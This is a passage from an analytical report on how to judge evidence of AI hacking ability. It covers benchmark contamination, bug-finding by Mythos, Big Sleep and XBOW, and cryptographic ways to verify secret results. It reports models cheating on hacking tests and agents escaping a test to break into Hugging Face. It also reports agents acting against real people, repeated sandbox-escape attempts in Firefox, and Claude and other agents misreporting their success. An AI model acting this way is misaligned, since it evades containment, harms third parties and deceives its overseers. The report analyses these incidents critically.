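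Data contamination can also make a test too easy. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary source that draws on OpenAI's announcement, reports that the model's score fell from 100 to 39 percent when a benchmark was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new tasks may also have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. ExploitBench could be contaminated too, because its flaws and their patches are already known. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability, so a success is stronger evidence if someone has checked how the model achieved it.

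Test scores understate a model's ability when testers do too little to draw it out. UK AISI uses a simple scaffold and a small token budget for its short tasks, and it made no special effort to get the best from GLM-5.2. It accepts lower scores so that results are comparable. It thinks this approach slightly underestimates open models, in which case their real lag may be shorter than four to seven months.

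Changes to test conditions can also make scores harder to compare. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a test. UK AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had given agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. Where the new controls remove some of those tools, later scores may be lower for reasons unrelated to the models.

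### The model or the system around it?

Riegler and colleagues argue that many tests credit the model with work that the surrounding software did. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and searched it with a language model roughly a thousandth the size of the largest ones. The model was part of a system that also scanned the code for suspicious patterns and ran the program on inputs the researchers had prepared by hand. The whole system found all nine flaws.

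When the researchers then removed the pattern scanner and the prepared inputs, the same model triggered none of the nine flaws and pointed to the right line of code for only two. Only one of the full system's finds had been credited to the model, and another component had also found that flaw. Reporting that "a small AI model found nine out of nine" would have been badly misleading.

The test covered one small program, and the researchers had improved their system through five versions while testing it on the same nine flaws. They concede that the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would do on other software. They also didn't vary the size of the model, so they can't say whether a stronger one would have needed the extra components. But they cite separate work in which a leading model scored from 20 to 80 percent on the same 89 tasks, depending on the scaffold.

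The objection is weaker against UK AISI's and CAISI's comparisons between models, because both institutes use fairly plain scaffolds that do little of the hacking. When two models with similar tools and budgets get very different scores, the difference is most likely due to the models. The objection is stronger against claims about the most a model can do, because it might do far more with a better scaffold.

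Riegler and colleagues also address the argument that good scaffolds take rare expertise to build, so restricting powerful models still stops most attackers. They accept this for a typical attacker, but not for states and organised criminals, who can build their own. Once someone publishes a scaffold, others can use it.

### Published tests as substitutes for secret ones

Published tests are most useful for judging secret programmes that use the same models. An agency with unrestricted access to GPT-6 Astra can presumably do at least as well on targets like Zero Energy as UK AISI did. Secret tests probably also rank models in a similar order. A secret test of general hacking ability is unlikely to have put Kimi K3 above the leading American models of July 2026.

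A model's success rate on a public test doesn't predict its rate on a secret one. A secret test might include live defenders, which would lower the rate, or give the model private exploits and a scaffold built for one target, which would raise it. A model that scores 60 percent on a public test could score 10 or 95 percent on a secret one. Public tests also reveal little about skills that matter to spies, such as staying unnoticed in a network for months.

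Published results can also be late. UK AISI made its 4.7-month estimate internally in February 2026, but new models had exceeded that trend by the time it described the estimate in its May post. Because CAISI's reports on unreleased American models have stopped, outsiders depend more on UK AISI and on the companies themselves.

Public tests help in assessing Senator Warner's claim that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems. By June 2026 UK AISI had shown that Mythos Preview could often take over a small, weakly defended network once it was inside. Break-ins are therefore plausible if the testers gave Mythos a way in and the networks were weak behind their outer defences. Public tests give less support to the idea that a model of that period could defeat well-hardened networks, since GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved Zero Energy. But GPT-5.6 Sol is a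 different company's model, and UK AISI's December results don't include Mythos. UK AISI expects to test other companies' models, and a score for Mythos on Zero Energy would be a better public check on Warner's claim than any now available.

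## What do commercial use and real attacks show?

Companies sell automated hacking tools and use AI to search real software for flaws, and attackers sometimes use AI too. Because the targets are real, this evidence avoids the main weakness of practice systems. It can show that AI is able to do something, does it reliably, or does it cheaply, but most public evidence shows only that AI is able to do it.

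### Mayhem at the Pentagon

Mayhem, the winner of DARPA's 2016 contest, has been on the market longest. CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used* reports that a little over a year after the contest, Mayhem's developer, ForAllSecure, won a two-year Pentagon contract worth at least $1 million. The contract was to find flaws in military software, including software for Navy ships and aircraft, and covered only defensive uses. David Brumley, the company's chief executive, said the Pentagon was mainly interested in Mayhem's ability to repair software automatically.

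A five-year contract followed in April 2020, worth $45 million according to Eversden (2020). ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* calls this sum a ceiling, so it doesn't show how much the armed forces spent or how often they used the product. Eversden describes a tool that finds bugs and shows users how to trigger them, but doesn't mention automatic repair. A year later, Cary found that such tools were used only piecemeal and wrote that they were not trustworthy enough to patch software automatically.

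The military users had worked with prototypes for more than three years before the second contract. They had seen Mayhem run on their own software, so their decision to continue is better evidence of its value than a first purchase would be. But Brumley had set aside Mayhem's offensive features when he turned it into a bug-finding product, so we can learn almost nothing from the contracts about how well it could attack.

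A sale also depends on qualities that have little to do with hacking. Brumley told Eversden that a contest entry only has to work for its developers, while a product has to install repeatedly at unfamiliar sites. ForAllSecure went through ten versions and added tutorials.

### Firefox

Early in 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Firefox browser for flaws. Anthropic says it scanned nearly 6,000 source files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's maker. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* confirms 22 security flaws, 14 of them high-severity, and 90 other bugs. These add up to 112, so every report apparently identified a real bug, but only about a fifth of the bugs affected security. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes the rest as problems such as crashes and logic errors.

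People did much of the checking. Three Anthropic researchers verified the first flaw by hand. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk, even unchecked, and Mozilla's engineers sorted them. Mozilla says the sorting went quickly because each report came with a short test that reproduced the bug.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that engineers assign a "high" rating based on the type of crash and generally don't build exploits, so the rating doesn't mean that an attacker could use the flaw. The engineers assume that an attacker with enough time might be able to. An attacker would usually also need to chain several flaws together, because Firefox confines each website to a sandbox.

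Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaws. It spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts and got two working exploits, both of which worked only in a test version of the browser that had no sandbox. The model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. This result is more credible because it makes the model look weaker, although it also suited Anthropic's argument that defenders had the advantage for the moment.

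Mozilla's Firefox 150 release later fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that this is more than ten times what Opus 4.6 had found. But Anthropic's staff ran the Opus 4.6 search over two weeks, while Mozilla ran the Mythos Preview search with a scaffold that its engineers had since built and tuned for Firefox. Mozilla credits both the better models and its own better methods, so the tenfold increase doesn't measure the difference between the models.

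Outsiders who checked the 271 against public records would have found different numbers. Security flaws usually get a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue of known flaws. But Mozilla groups the flaws its own staff find, and it used three CVE numbers for 316 bugs in version 150, including some it had found by other means. Mozilla's security fixes in April totalled 423, including 41 for bugs found by outside reporters and some for bugs found with older techniques such as fuzzing.

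Mozilla is a fairly good source. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, which suggests the bugs were real, and Mozilla published a dozen of the reports for others to inspect. But it had early access to Mythos, and it would rather the public see a successful clean-up than a browser that had contained hundreds of flaws, some of them 15 or 20 years old.

### Project Glasswing and curl

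In an update on 22 May 2026, Anthropic announced that Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Outsiders can't check this number because Anthropic doesn't list the flaws or explain who rated them. It also credits the total first to itself and about 50 partners together, then to the partners alone. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, reported 2,000 bugs and considered 400 of them high or critical severity.

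Anthropic gives much more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The table shows what happened to those 6,202.

| Stage, by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| Reviewers judged them real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers judged them real and high or critical | 1,094 |
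| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | about 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |
| A public advisory had appeared | 65 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. They judged that 91 percent of the flaws they examined were real but agreed with the model's high or critical rating for only 62 percent. Some flaws went to maintainers without this review because the maintainers had asked for them directly.

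Anthropic projects that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws will turn out to be real and serious. This assumes the 4,450 unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones. Without that assumption, the number could be anywhere from 1,094, if none of the unchecked flaws qualify, to 5,544, if all of them do. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose which flaws to check first. If reviewers began with the most convincing ones, its projection is too high.

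The 75 patches are the part of the record that depends least on Anthropic. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that 1,596 flaws of all severities were reported to 281 projects and 97 were patched. Most reports were less than 90 days old, the usual time allowed before disclosure, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, so the low patch rate isn't evidence that the flaws weren't real. But it does mean that outsiders could confirm only a small part of the claimed total that spring.

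The total will also grow for reasons unrelated to the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company offered access to about 150 more organisations in June. Four times as many users would probably find more flaws with the same system.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, got a less impressive result. The Linux Foundation was supposed to give open-source projects access to Mythos, but Stenberg never received it, and someone else eventually ran the model on curl for him. OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that the model listed five "confirmed" security issues in 178,000 lines of code. Curl's developers accepted one as a new, low-severity vulnerability. According to OffSeq, three of the others were already known and the fourth was an ordinary bug. In a post quoted by the link-sharing site bubbles.town, Stenberg concluded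 that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing".

One in five is far below the 91 percent that the security firms judged real, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. A flaw can be real without being new, so a reviewer might have accepted reports that curl's developers rejected. Other AI tools had also searched curl before Mythos did, so there was less left to find. Stenberg has a reason to favour the explanation that his software is in good shape, and one scan that he didn't run himself is a small test. His result still shows that a model's own label of "confirmed" is weak evidence that a flaw is real.

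### Big Sleep

Big Sleep is an AI agent from Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers. In August 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found about 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software. A spokesperson quoted by Dataconomy (2025) said that the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and that an expert had checked each report before Google sent it. This check matters because outsiders never saw the reports that the expert rejected.

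Google's *A summer of security* links to a public list of the flaws Big Sleep has disclosed, so outsiders can examine each one. Most of those in the video software FFmpeg were rated low or medium severity, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). One concerned a format from a 1995 video game and affected the game's first 10 to 20 frames. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* recounts how FFmpeg's volunteers used that phrase for the report. They objected to a rich company sending them work without a fix, though the bug could still be real. Their complaint is a good reason not to assume that 20 flaws give an attacker 20 ways into a computer.

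Google made the bolder claim that Big Sleep had helped stop attackers who were about to use a flaw in the database software SQLite. It believed this was a first for an AI agent. SecurityWeek confirmed that SQLite's developers patched the flaw in June 2025 but found no other details. The patch establishes that Big Sleep helped find a real flaw, but only Google has said that attackers were about to use it.

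The numbers are much larger for Google's own browser, Chrome. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that two recent versions fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Big Sleep and a related tool now examine new code every 24 hours and, in May 2026, stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. SecurityWeek attributes the 1,072 fixes to a different AI system, built on Google's Gemini model, but Google doesn't say how many of the bugs each source found. Outside researchers had sent Google more reports by March than in all of 2025, so they probably found some of the bugs.

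Google both develops the AI and maintains Chrome, so a bug can enter the count without anyone outside the company agreeing that it is real or serious. Chrome's code is mostly public, so a determined outsider could examine the fixes, but not the false alarms or unsuccessful searches.

### XBOW on HackerOne

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its systems. HackerOne runs bounties for many companies and ranks the participants. In 2025 an AI system from the start-up XBOW reached first place in the American ranking. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, then claimed that the system ranked first worldwide for the second quarter.

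XBOW's system attacked live websites without seeing their source code. This was much closer to a real attacker's position than reading Firefox's code, as Mythos did. The companies that owned the websites also judged the reports, and they had no stake in XBOW's success.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* claims that the companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue. The figures in the same post contradict this:

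| Status of the report | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Accepted but not resolved ("triaged") | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| "Informative" | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |

The companies had decided on 886 reports and accepted 433, or 49 percent. The share rises to 72 percent if duplicates are counted, since a duplicate usually describes a real flaw that somebody else reported first. Some of the "informative" reports may also have described real flaws, because XBOW says many came from companies whose rules excluded that type of flaw. At least half of the reports were probably sound, which is a good result against live systems but well short of "every" report.

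The severity figures also need care. XBOW reports that companies rated 885 of its submissions from the previous 90 days, including 54 as critical and 242 as high. But the accepted, duplicate and undecided reports total only 799. Unless the two sets of figures cover different submissions, at least 86 of the ratings belong to reports that companies had classed as informative or not applicable. *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, from NYU, where XBOW's lead researcher teaches, credits the system with 285 vulnerabilities and doesn't explain why its number is lower.

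XBOW's staff helped prepare the lists of targets and reviewed each report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required, although the company calls the system fully autonomous. Additional software picked out promising websites and tested whether apparent attacks had worked. The acceptance rate therefore measures the AI model, this software and the reviewers together.

First place is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds, because HackerOne ranks participants by total points and XBOW's system can scan thousands of websites at once. A person who breaks into half of the 20 websites they have time to try would rank below a machine that breaks into 2% of 5,000. XBOW doesn't disclose how many websites its system tried.

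Payouts would help to show how much the companies valued the reports, but XBOW gives no total. It says that most of the 303 accepted but unresolved reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which generally don't pay for reports. Where programmes did pay, the companies had a financial reason to call a flaw minor or a duplicate.

### What the counts leave out

A count of the flaws an AI found is hard to interpret without knowing how many of its reports were wrong, how many flaws it missed, and how much the search cost. Companies rarely publish any of these numbers.

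Maintainers know most about wrong reports. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 because of the volume of AI-generated junk. LWN reports that Stenberg had asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Maintainers therefore can't calculate a reliable error rate for AI reports alone. The junk also hid some good reports. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026) relays Stenberg's estimate that more than 100 sound AI-assisted reports had led to corrections.

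This changed within weeks. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk was no longer a problem, while reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. But most of the better reports still didn't describe vulnerabilities. In one batch of 45 AI findings, Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five vulnerabilities, or 11 percent. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026 describes a list of 22 issues from an engineer at Trail of Bits, who was presumably using OpenAI's models. Curl had confirmed one of them by then.

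Each wrong report takes up the maintainers' time. Google says its Chrome team used to spend between five and 30 minutes or more assessing one report by hand. If each report took 30 minutes and one in nine described a real vulnerability, a team would spend four and a half hours for every vulnerability it confirmed. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes.

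The same 11 percent of findings that are real would be more useful to an attacker, who can keep those five and discard the 40 useless ones without answering anyone. Errors that exhaust maintainers may hardly matter to an intelligence agency with enough staff and computing power. The agency would still have to turn the flaws into exploits, which Opus 4.6 did only twice in several hundred attempts.

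Missed flaws usually can't be counted, because nobody knows how many a program contains. DARPA could calculate the share that its contestants found only because the organisers had planted the flaws. For Firefox, Mythos Preview's later search allows a rough estimate. If nearly all of the 271 bugs it identified were already there in February, Opus 4.6 had found 22 of at least 293, or no more than 8 percent. This isn't a fair grade for Opus 4.6, since its search was shorter and less thorough, but it shows how many flaws can remain after an AI search that everyone involved considered a success.

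Mozilla also reported finding many failed attempts in its logs by the models to escape the sandbox through a route that engineers had already closed. Developers rarely mention such failures, and these are useful evidence that good defences still stopped the models in the spring of 2026. Mozilla gave no count, so outsiders can't work out how often an attempt succeeded.

Published costs are even rarer. Anthropic gives a figure of $4,000 for two exploits, which excludes the salaries of the researchers who designed the test. It also says that finding a flaw costs about a tenth as much as exploiting one, but doesn't give the amount. Neither Google nor XBOW gives a cost per flaw.

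### The 2025 espionage campaign

Real attacks are better evidence than bug hunting of what AI can do in a real operation, because attackers have to get in and steal something, while bug hunters work with permission and usually stop once they have demonstrated a flaw. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. AI reportedly did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the campaign.

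Security researchers criticised the report for leaving out indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can use to look for the same attackers on their own systems. Anthropic didn't name the victims either, so outsiders couldn't independently confirm the break-ins. The company first announced that the attack made thousands of requests per second, then had to correct this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

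The figure of 80 to 90 percent is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. People chose the targets and approved a handful of important steps in each attack. If software sends thousands of requests while a person makes five decisions, the software does nearly all the work by volume, but the attack may still depend on those decisions. We also can't tell from the report how the group would have done without Claude. Skilled state hackers broke into organisations long before they had AI, so Claude may have saved the group time without helping it reach targets it couldn't have reached before.

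Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The company had little to gain by inventing this, and the admission fits the false alarms that maintainers see. Anthropic had more to gain from the overall story, which made its model look powerful and its security team vigilant, though it also had to admit that its product had helped spies. The report is reasonable evidence that a state-linked group used AI for much of a real operation, but weak evidence about how much the AI contributed to the few successes.

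### Agents that got out of a test

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents is far better documented than Mythos's alleged break-in to classified systems, because OpenAI and two outside groups published reports on the Hugging Face attack. But the outside groups presumably depended on OpenAI for the transcripts they analysed.

The incident partly answers the objection that AI agents succeed only on networks built for practice. Nobody had set up Hugging Face's servers as a solvable exercise or switched off their protections for the test. No human hacker directed the agents towards the company either, whereas people chose the targets in the espionage campaign.

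The incident can't be used to estimate a success rate, because an agent's failed attempts to break into a company may go unnoticed. It also doesn't show that such an attack is cheap, because a leading AI company can give its agents far more computing power than most criminals could afford.

UK AISI disclosed that its agents had acted against real people during a test. This is weaker evidence of hacking ability, because an agent can harm someone online without breaking into anything. Both organisations had reason to play these events down, since each had failed to contain its own agents. This makes OpenAI's admission more believable, but OpenAI was also describing the power of a product it sells.

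### Possible, reliable or cheap

The kinds of evidence differ in what they can establish and in who has a motive to distort them.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Motives to inflate or conceal |
|---|---|---|
| A government contract | The buyer expects the tool to be useful | The seller gains from a large headline figure, and the buyer may hide how it uses the tool |
| A flaw that maintainers confirm | AI can find flaws of that kind | AI companies gain from high counts, and maintainers may play down flaws in their own software |
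| A record of bounty reports | How often companies accept what the system sends | The seller wants a high rank, and the companies save money by rejecting reports |
| An attack that an AI company reports | Attackers used AI in a real operation | The company gains from looking vigilant, while attackers and victims usually prefer silence |
| A break-in during a test | AI agents can get into a real network | The developer wants to limit the blame, but may also want its model to look powerful |

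XBOW's acceptance rate and the security firms' review of Mythos's findings come closest to measuring reliability, but they measure how often a report is right, not how often an attack works. The best public figure for cost is $2,000 per exploit, from a test with the browser's main protection removed.

Known attacks are also an incomplete sample of what attackers do with AI. An AI company can watch for misuse on its own service, but it can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded and run themselves. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote the code used to break in. An intelligence agency that used its own copy of a model and private exploits would probably not appear in any of these records unless someone caught it during the attack.

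## How could secret results be checked without publishing them?

An agency that hacks with AI may leave no trace in public records, so outsiders depend on what it tells them. The agency could make its statements checkable without revealing the secret. It could use cryptography to show that nobody has altered a result since a certain date, and it could let trusted outsiders inspect the result in private. Anthropic has used both methods for software flaws that its models found.

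### Committing to a result with a hash

MD5, the fingerprinting formula that Flame's makers exploited, is an old example of a hash function, and SHA-3 is a modern one. Changing one letter of a file gives it a completely different fingerprint, or hash. To commit to a secret result, its holder takes these steps:

1. Write the result in a file and add a long random number.
2. Compute the file's hash and publish it where other people will keep dated copies.
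3. When the need for secrecy ends, publish the file, including the random number.

Anyone can then compute the hash of the released file and compare it with the hash published earlier. If the two match, the file has not changed since the earlier hash was published.

The random number matters most when the result is short. Suppose the NSA published the hash of a model's score, rounded to a whole percentage. There are only 101 possible scores, so a foreign agency could hash all of them and see which one matched. If the NSA hashed the score together with a random 256-bit number, the agency would have to guess that number too, which no computer could do.

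It must also be practically impossible to find two files with the same hash. Otherwise the holder could prepare one file reporting a success and another reporting a failure, and decide later which to release. MD5 no longer gives this protection, but SHA-3 does.

Anthropic used hashes when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so they could describe very few. They published 15 SHA-3 hashes of reports and exploits, including attacks on web browsers, a way past a phone's lock screen, and flaws in cryptography libraries. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

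In mid-July all 15 hashes were still on the page, and its list of edits recorded no reveal, although Anthropic could have added links without listing the change. The deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement was 20 August, so this doesn't show that the company broke its promise. But one of the cryptography flaws became public on the day of the announcement, so there was less reason to keep the report on it sealed for three months.

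### What a matching hash proves

A match proves that the holder had the file by the date outsiders first saw the hash, but not that the file is any good. Carlini and colleagues warn that, until the reveal, the files behind their hashes "could be empty".

Even after a report is published, its hash doesn't show how many attempts failed. Mythos Preview's most serious find in the operating system OpenBSD came from a run that cost less than $50, but Anthropic had made about a thousand such runs for a total of almost $20,000. Readers checking a hash of the report couldn't tell this from a success on the first try. They know about the other runs only because Carlini and colleagues chose to mention them.

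A dishonest holder could also publish hashes of 100 guesses about where a browser has a flaw, then reveal only the guess that turned out to be right. Keeping every hash on a public list would expose this, because outsiders could see how many guesses the holder never revealed.

Judging whether a flaw matters requires knowledge of the software. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, confirmed a flaw that Anthropic had reported in Firecracker, a program for running virtual machines. AWS listed the affected versions and explained that the flaw affects only users who have switched on an optional feature, which readers could not have learned from a hash.

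### Anthropic's ledger

In May 2026 Anthropic started a public ledger of hashes for the flaws its models find in open-source software. The ledger had 7,349 entries as of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Each entry shows only a hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the program's maintainers. The entry then also shows the flaw's severity, and the program's name is added only when the disclosure period ends.

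Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of each hashed file: the program and version, the location of the flaw, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it, and a separate hash of the working demonstration. The list doesn't mention a random number, which would make the contents harder to guess, but the exact wording of a long report is already hard to guess. Anthropic says it never removes a hash. If it retracts a finding before revealing it, the entry stays and is marked "withdrawn". Outsiders can count withdrawn entries, but they can't tell whether a particular one was a mistake, a duplicate or a corrected report.

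The ledger lists public advisories for 98 different findings, or 1.3 percent of its entries. Anthropic may have opened others that have no advisory, so 98 is the minimum number opened. Outsiders can't match the 15 hashes from April to entries in the ledger, because Anthropic used a different version of SHA-3 for the April hashes and arranged the documents differently.

The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its hashes. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and says it can be earlier than the day it computed the hash, so the date of the first independent copy is a safer starting point for outsiders. For example, Coopersmith (2026) copied the opening totals to a public security mailing list within a day or so of the launch, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic also publishes one hash covering the data behind each edition of the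 page. Anyone who saves that hash can later check whether the company has altered the figures.

Outside attention has already been useful. About three weeks after the launch, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found only 27 opened entries, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. Ten more findings were still sealed after the company's 90-day deadline. The ledger also left out a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, the only Mythos flaw with a catalogue number in the April announcement. It was listed by November. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, but anyone could repeat his count.

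### Proving that an exploit exists

A zero-knowledge proof can show outsiders immediately that a working exploit exists without revealing the exploit, whereas they can't learn anything about a secret from its hash until the holder reveals the secret. The claim being proved has to be precise, such as "I know an input that makes this version of this program overwrite memory it shouldn't touch."

One method starts by splitting the secret. Any number can be split into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, so 7 could become 52, −31 and −14. Someone who sees only two of the three learns nothing about the total. The prover splits the exploit in this way and works through the program as if three clerks each handled one part and wrote down every step. The prover and the person checking the claim, called the verifier, then do the following:

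1. The prover publishes a hash of each clerk's record.
2. The verifier picks two of the three records at random.
3. The prover opens those two, and the verifier checks that they match their hashes, follow the program's rules and agree with each other.

The third record stays sealed, so the exploit stays secret. If the prover has no working exploit, at least one of the three possible pairs of records must contain an error, and the verifier has at least a one-in-three chance of picking that pair. They repeat the process with a fresh random split each time:

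chance that a false claim survives *n* rounds ≤ (2/3)^*n*

After 50 rounds, the chance is at most about one in 640 million.

The main practical difficulty is the amount of computing. The prover has to account for every step the program takes while processing the exploit, and a processor carries out billions of steps a second. More efficient methods exist, but the work still grows with the length of the run, so an exploit against a short routine is much easier to prove than one against a whole browser.

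Anyone who checks the proof also learns which program has a flaw. The proof doesn't show whether an AI found the exploit, whether the AI had human help, or how many tries it took.

Zero-knowledge proofs work better for exploits against a fixed piece of software than for whole attacks, because nobody can exactly repeat a break-in to a live network when the network and its defenders change. Such a proof could not have settled Senator Warner's claim that Mythos broke into classified systems.

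### A study of unpublished flaws

A research team can publish detailed results without revealing the flaws it used. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in October 2026 on five pieces of software whose flaws had no public description or fix. The researchers had investigated the flaws in four of them and built the fifth themselves. One task was to exploit the flaw, and another was to repair it without breaking the software. Each agent had three hours per task. A program, not an AI judge, scored each result from 0 to 1.

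The table shows the average scores of seven AI systems, with the software's real names replaced by labels.

| Software | Attack | Repair | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENV-A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| ENV-B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| ENV-C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| ENV-D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| ENV-D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Attack scores were 0.164 higher on average. Anyone can recompute that figure from the table and see that it falls to 0.075 without ENV-D1. The two scores measure different things, so a higher attack score doesn't prove that attacking was easier.

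Repairs that seemed to work often failed later. In a series of contests, one agent repaired the software and another, which could read the repair, attacked it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, though some of these wins may have come from repairs that broke the program, which the rules also counted as wins for the attacker. In a separate check of 524 moments when the original exploit had stopped working, another exploit worked in 92, or 18 percent. Agents were also unreliable judges of their own work. In 9 of the 12 cases where an agent claimed to have completely repaired an unpublished flaw, it had not earned full marks.

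Heldt and colleagues withheld the software, the exploits, the repairs, the agents' logs and the detailed scoring rules. They replaced the names of the flaw types with labels such as "Group 1", because knowing the type might help someone find the flaw. They released the anonymised outcomes and the programs that analyse them, so others can recompute the numerical tables. They also invite researchers to request controlled access to the software and repeat the whole study.

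Recomputing a table doesn't explain its scores, though. Kimi K3 averaged 0.519 on the attack tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.133, even though UK AISI and CAISI had found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at building exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol may have refused some tasks, although a model from OpenAI's special programme for security work also scored 0.133. The five flaws may also have suited Kimi K3. Readers could probably find the reason in the agents' logs, but they need the researchers' permission to see them.

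Outsiders also have to trust the choice of tasks. The researchers picked software they knew well and wrote the scoring programs themselves. They warn that the sample isn't random and that they have no exact record of their rules for when to stop collecting data. If a military published the same kind of table for one of its tests, outsiders would have these same doubts, but they would know far more than they do about any secret American test.

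### Outside reviewers

A government could let outsiders with security clearances inspect a secret test and publish a short verdict. The June 2026 order seems to permit this, since it allows agencies to share assessments with researchers "as appropriate". The reviewers would need to see failed attempts as well as successes, and to choose for themselves which ones to examine.

Reviewers would not have to examine every attempt. Suppose an agency ran 500 attempts and misreported 50 of them. If the reviewers checked 50 attempts at random, they would have less than a 1 percent chance of missing all the misreported ones. To stop the agency from altering the selected logs before handing them over, the reviewers could ask it to publish a hash of all 500 logs before they make their selection.

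Anthropic has outside security firms review its models' findings confidentially. By November, six firms had examined 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent. In a published comparison, the firms' severity ratings exactly matched Claude's for 88 percent of findings, but the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, or 56 percent. Anthropic published this breakdown without revealing any unpatched flaws.

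But Anthropic hires the firms, and 3,225 of the 5,087 findings it had reported to maintainers did not go through this check. A government's reviewers would not be fully independent either, because the government grants their clearances and decides what they may publish. It could make them more independent by letting Congress choose them and by allowing them to say publicly that an agency had refused them access.

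### Release after a fixed delay

A fixed delay works only if outsiders know when it starts and ends. Garrity quotes Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, under which the company aims to share details after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first. But under the same rules, Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, may add 14 days if the maintainer is making progress, and can change the deadline in extenuating circumstances. These rules may be compatible, since a summary could come out before the full details, but an outsider looking at a sealed entry can't easily tell whether Anthropic is late.

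Different parts of a secret test need to stay secret for different lengths of time. The private exploits in RAND's study lasted almost seven years on average, so an agency has reason to protect an exploit for a long time. A model's test score becomes less sensitive much faster, because newer models soon replace it. Releasing scores after a year would reveal little sensitive information, but the scores would be useless as a warning. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete was growing almost sixfold a year. Delayed scores would mainly let the public check whether officials had told the truth.

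### Aggregate counts

A company can publish totals much sooner than details. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers rose from 1,596 to 5,087, and the number patched rose from 97 to 629. Readers can follow this progress without learning where the unpatched flaws are.

Governments can do the same for the flaws they find, but they would have to publish more than a percentage. Former NSA director Keith Alexander said the government tells software makers about roughly 90 percent of the flaws it discovers, which could mean that it kept one out of ten or 1,000 out of 10,000. A yearly report would have to give the number found, the number disclosed and the number kept. It should also indicate whether the disclosed flaws include old ones that the government had used for years, since it loses little by disclosing a flaw that is no longer very useful.

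Counts also need stable definitions. In November three of Anthropic's totals fell because the company had found many duplicates among its reported findings. Anthropic explained the change, so readers had no reason to suspect it was hiding something. Very small counts can also reveal too much. If an agency reported one flaw in "satellite control software", the few companies that make such software would know to look for it.

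### A minimal public record

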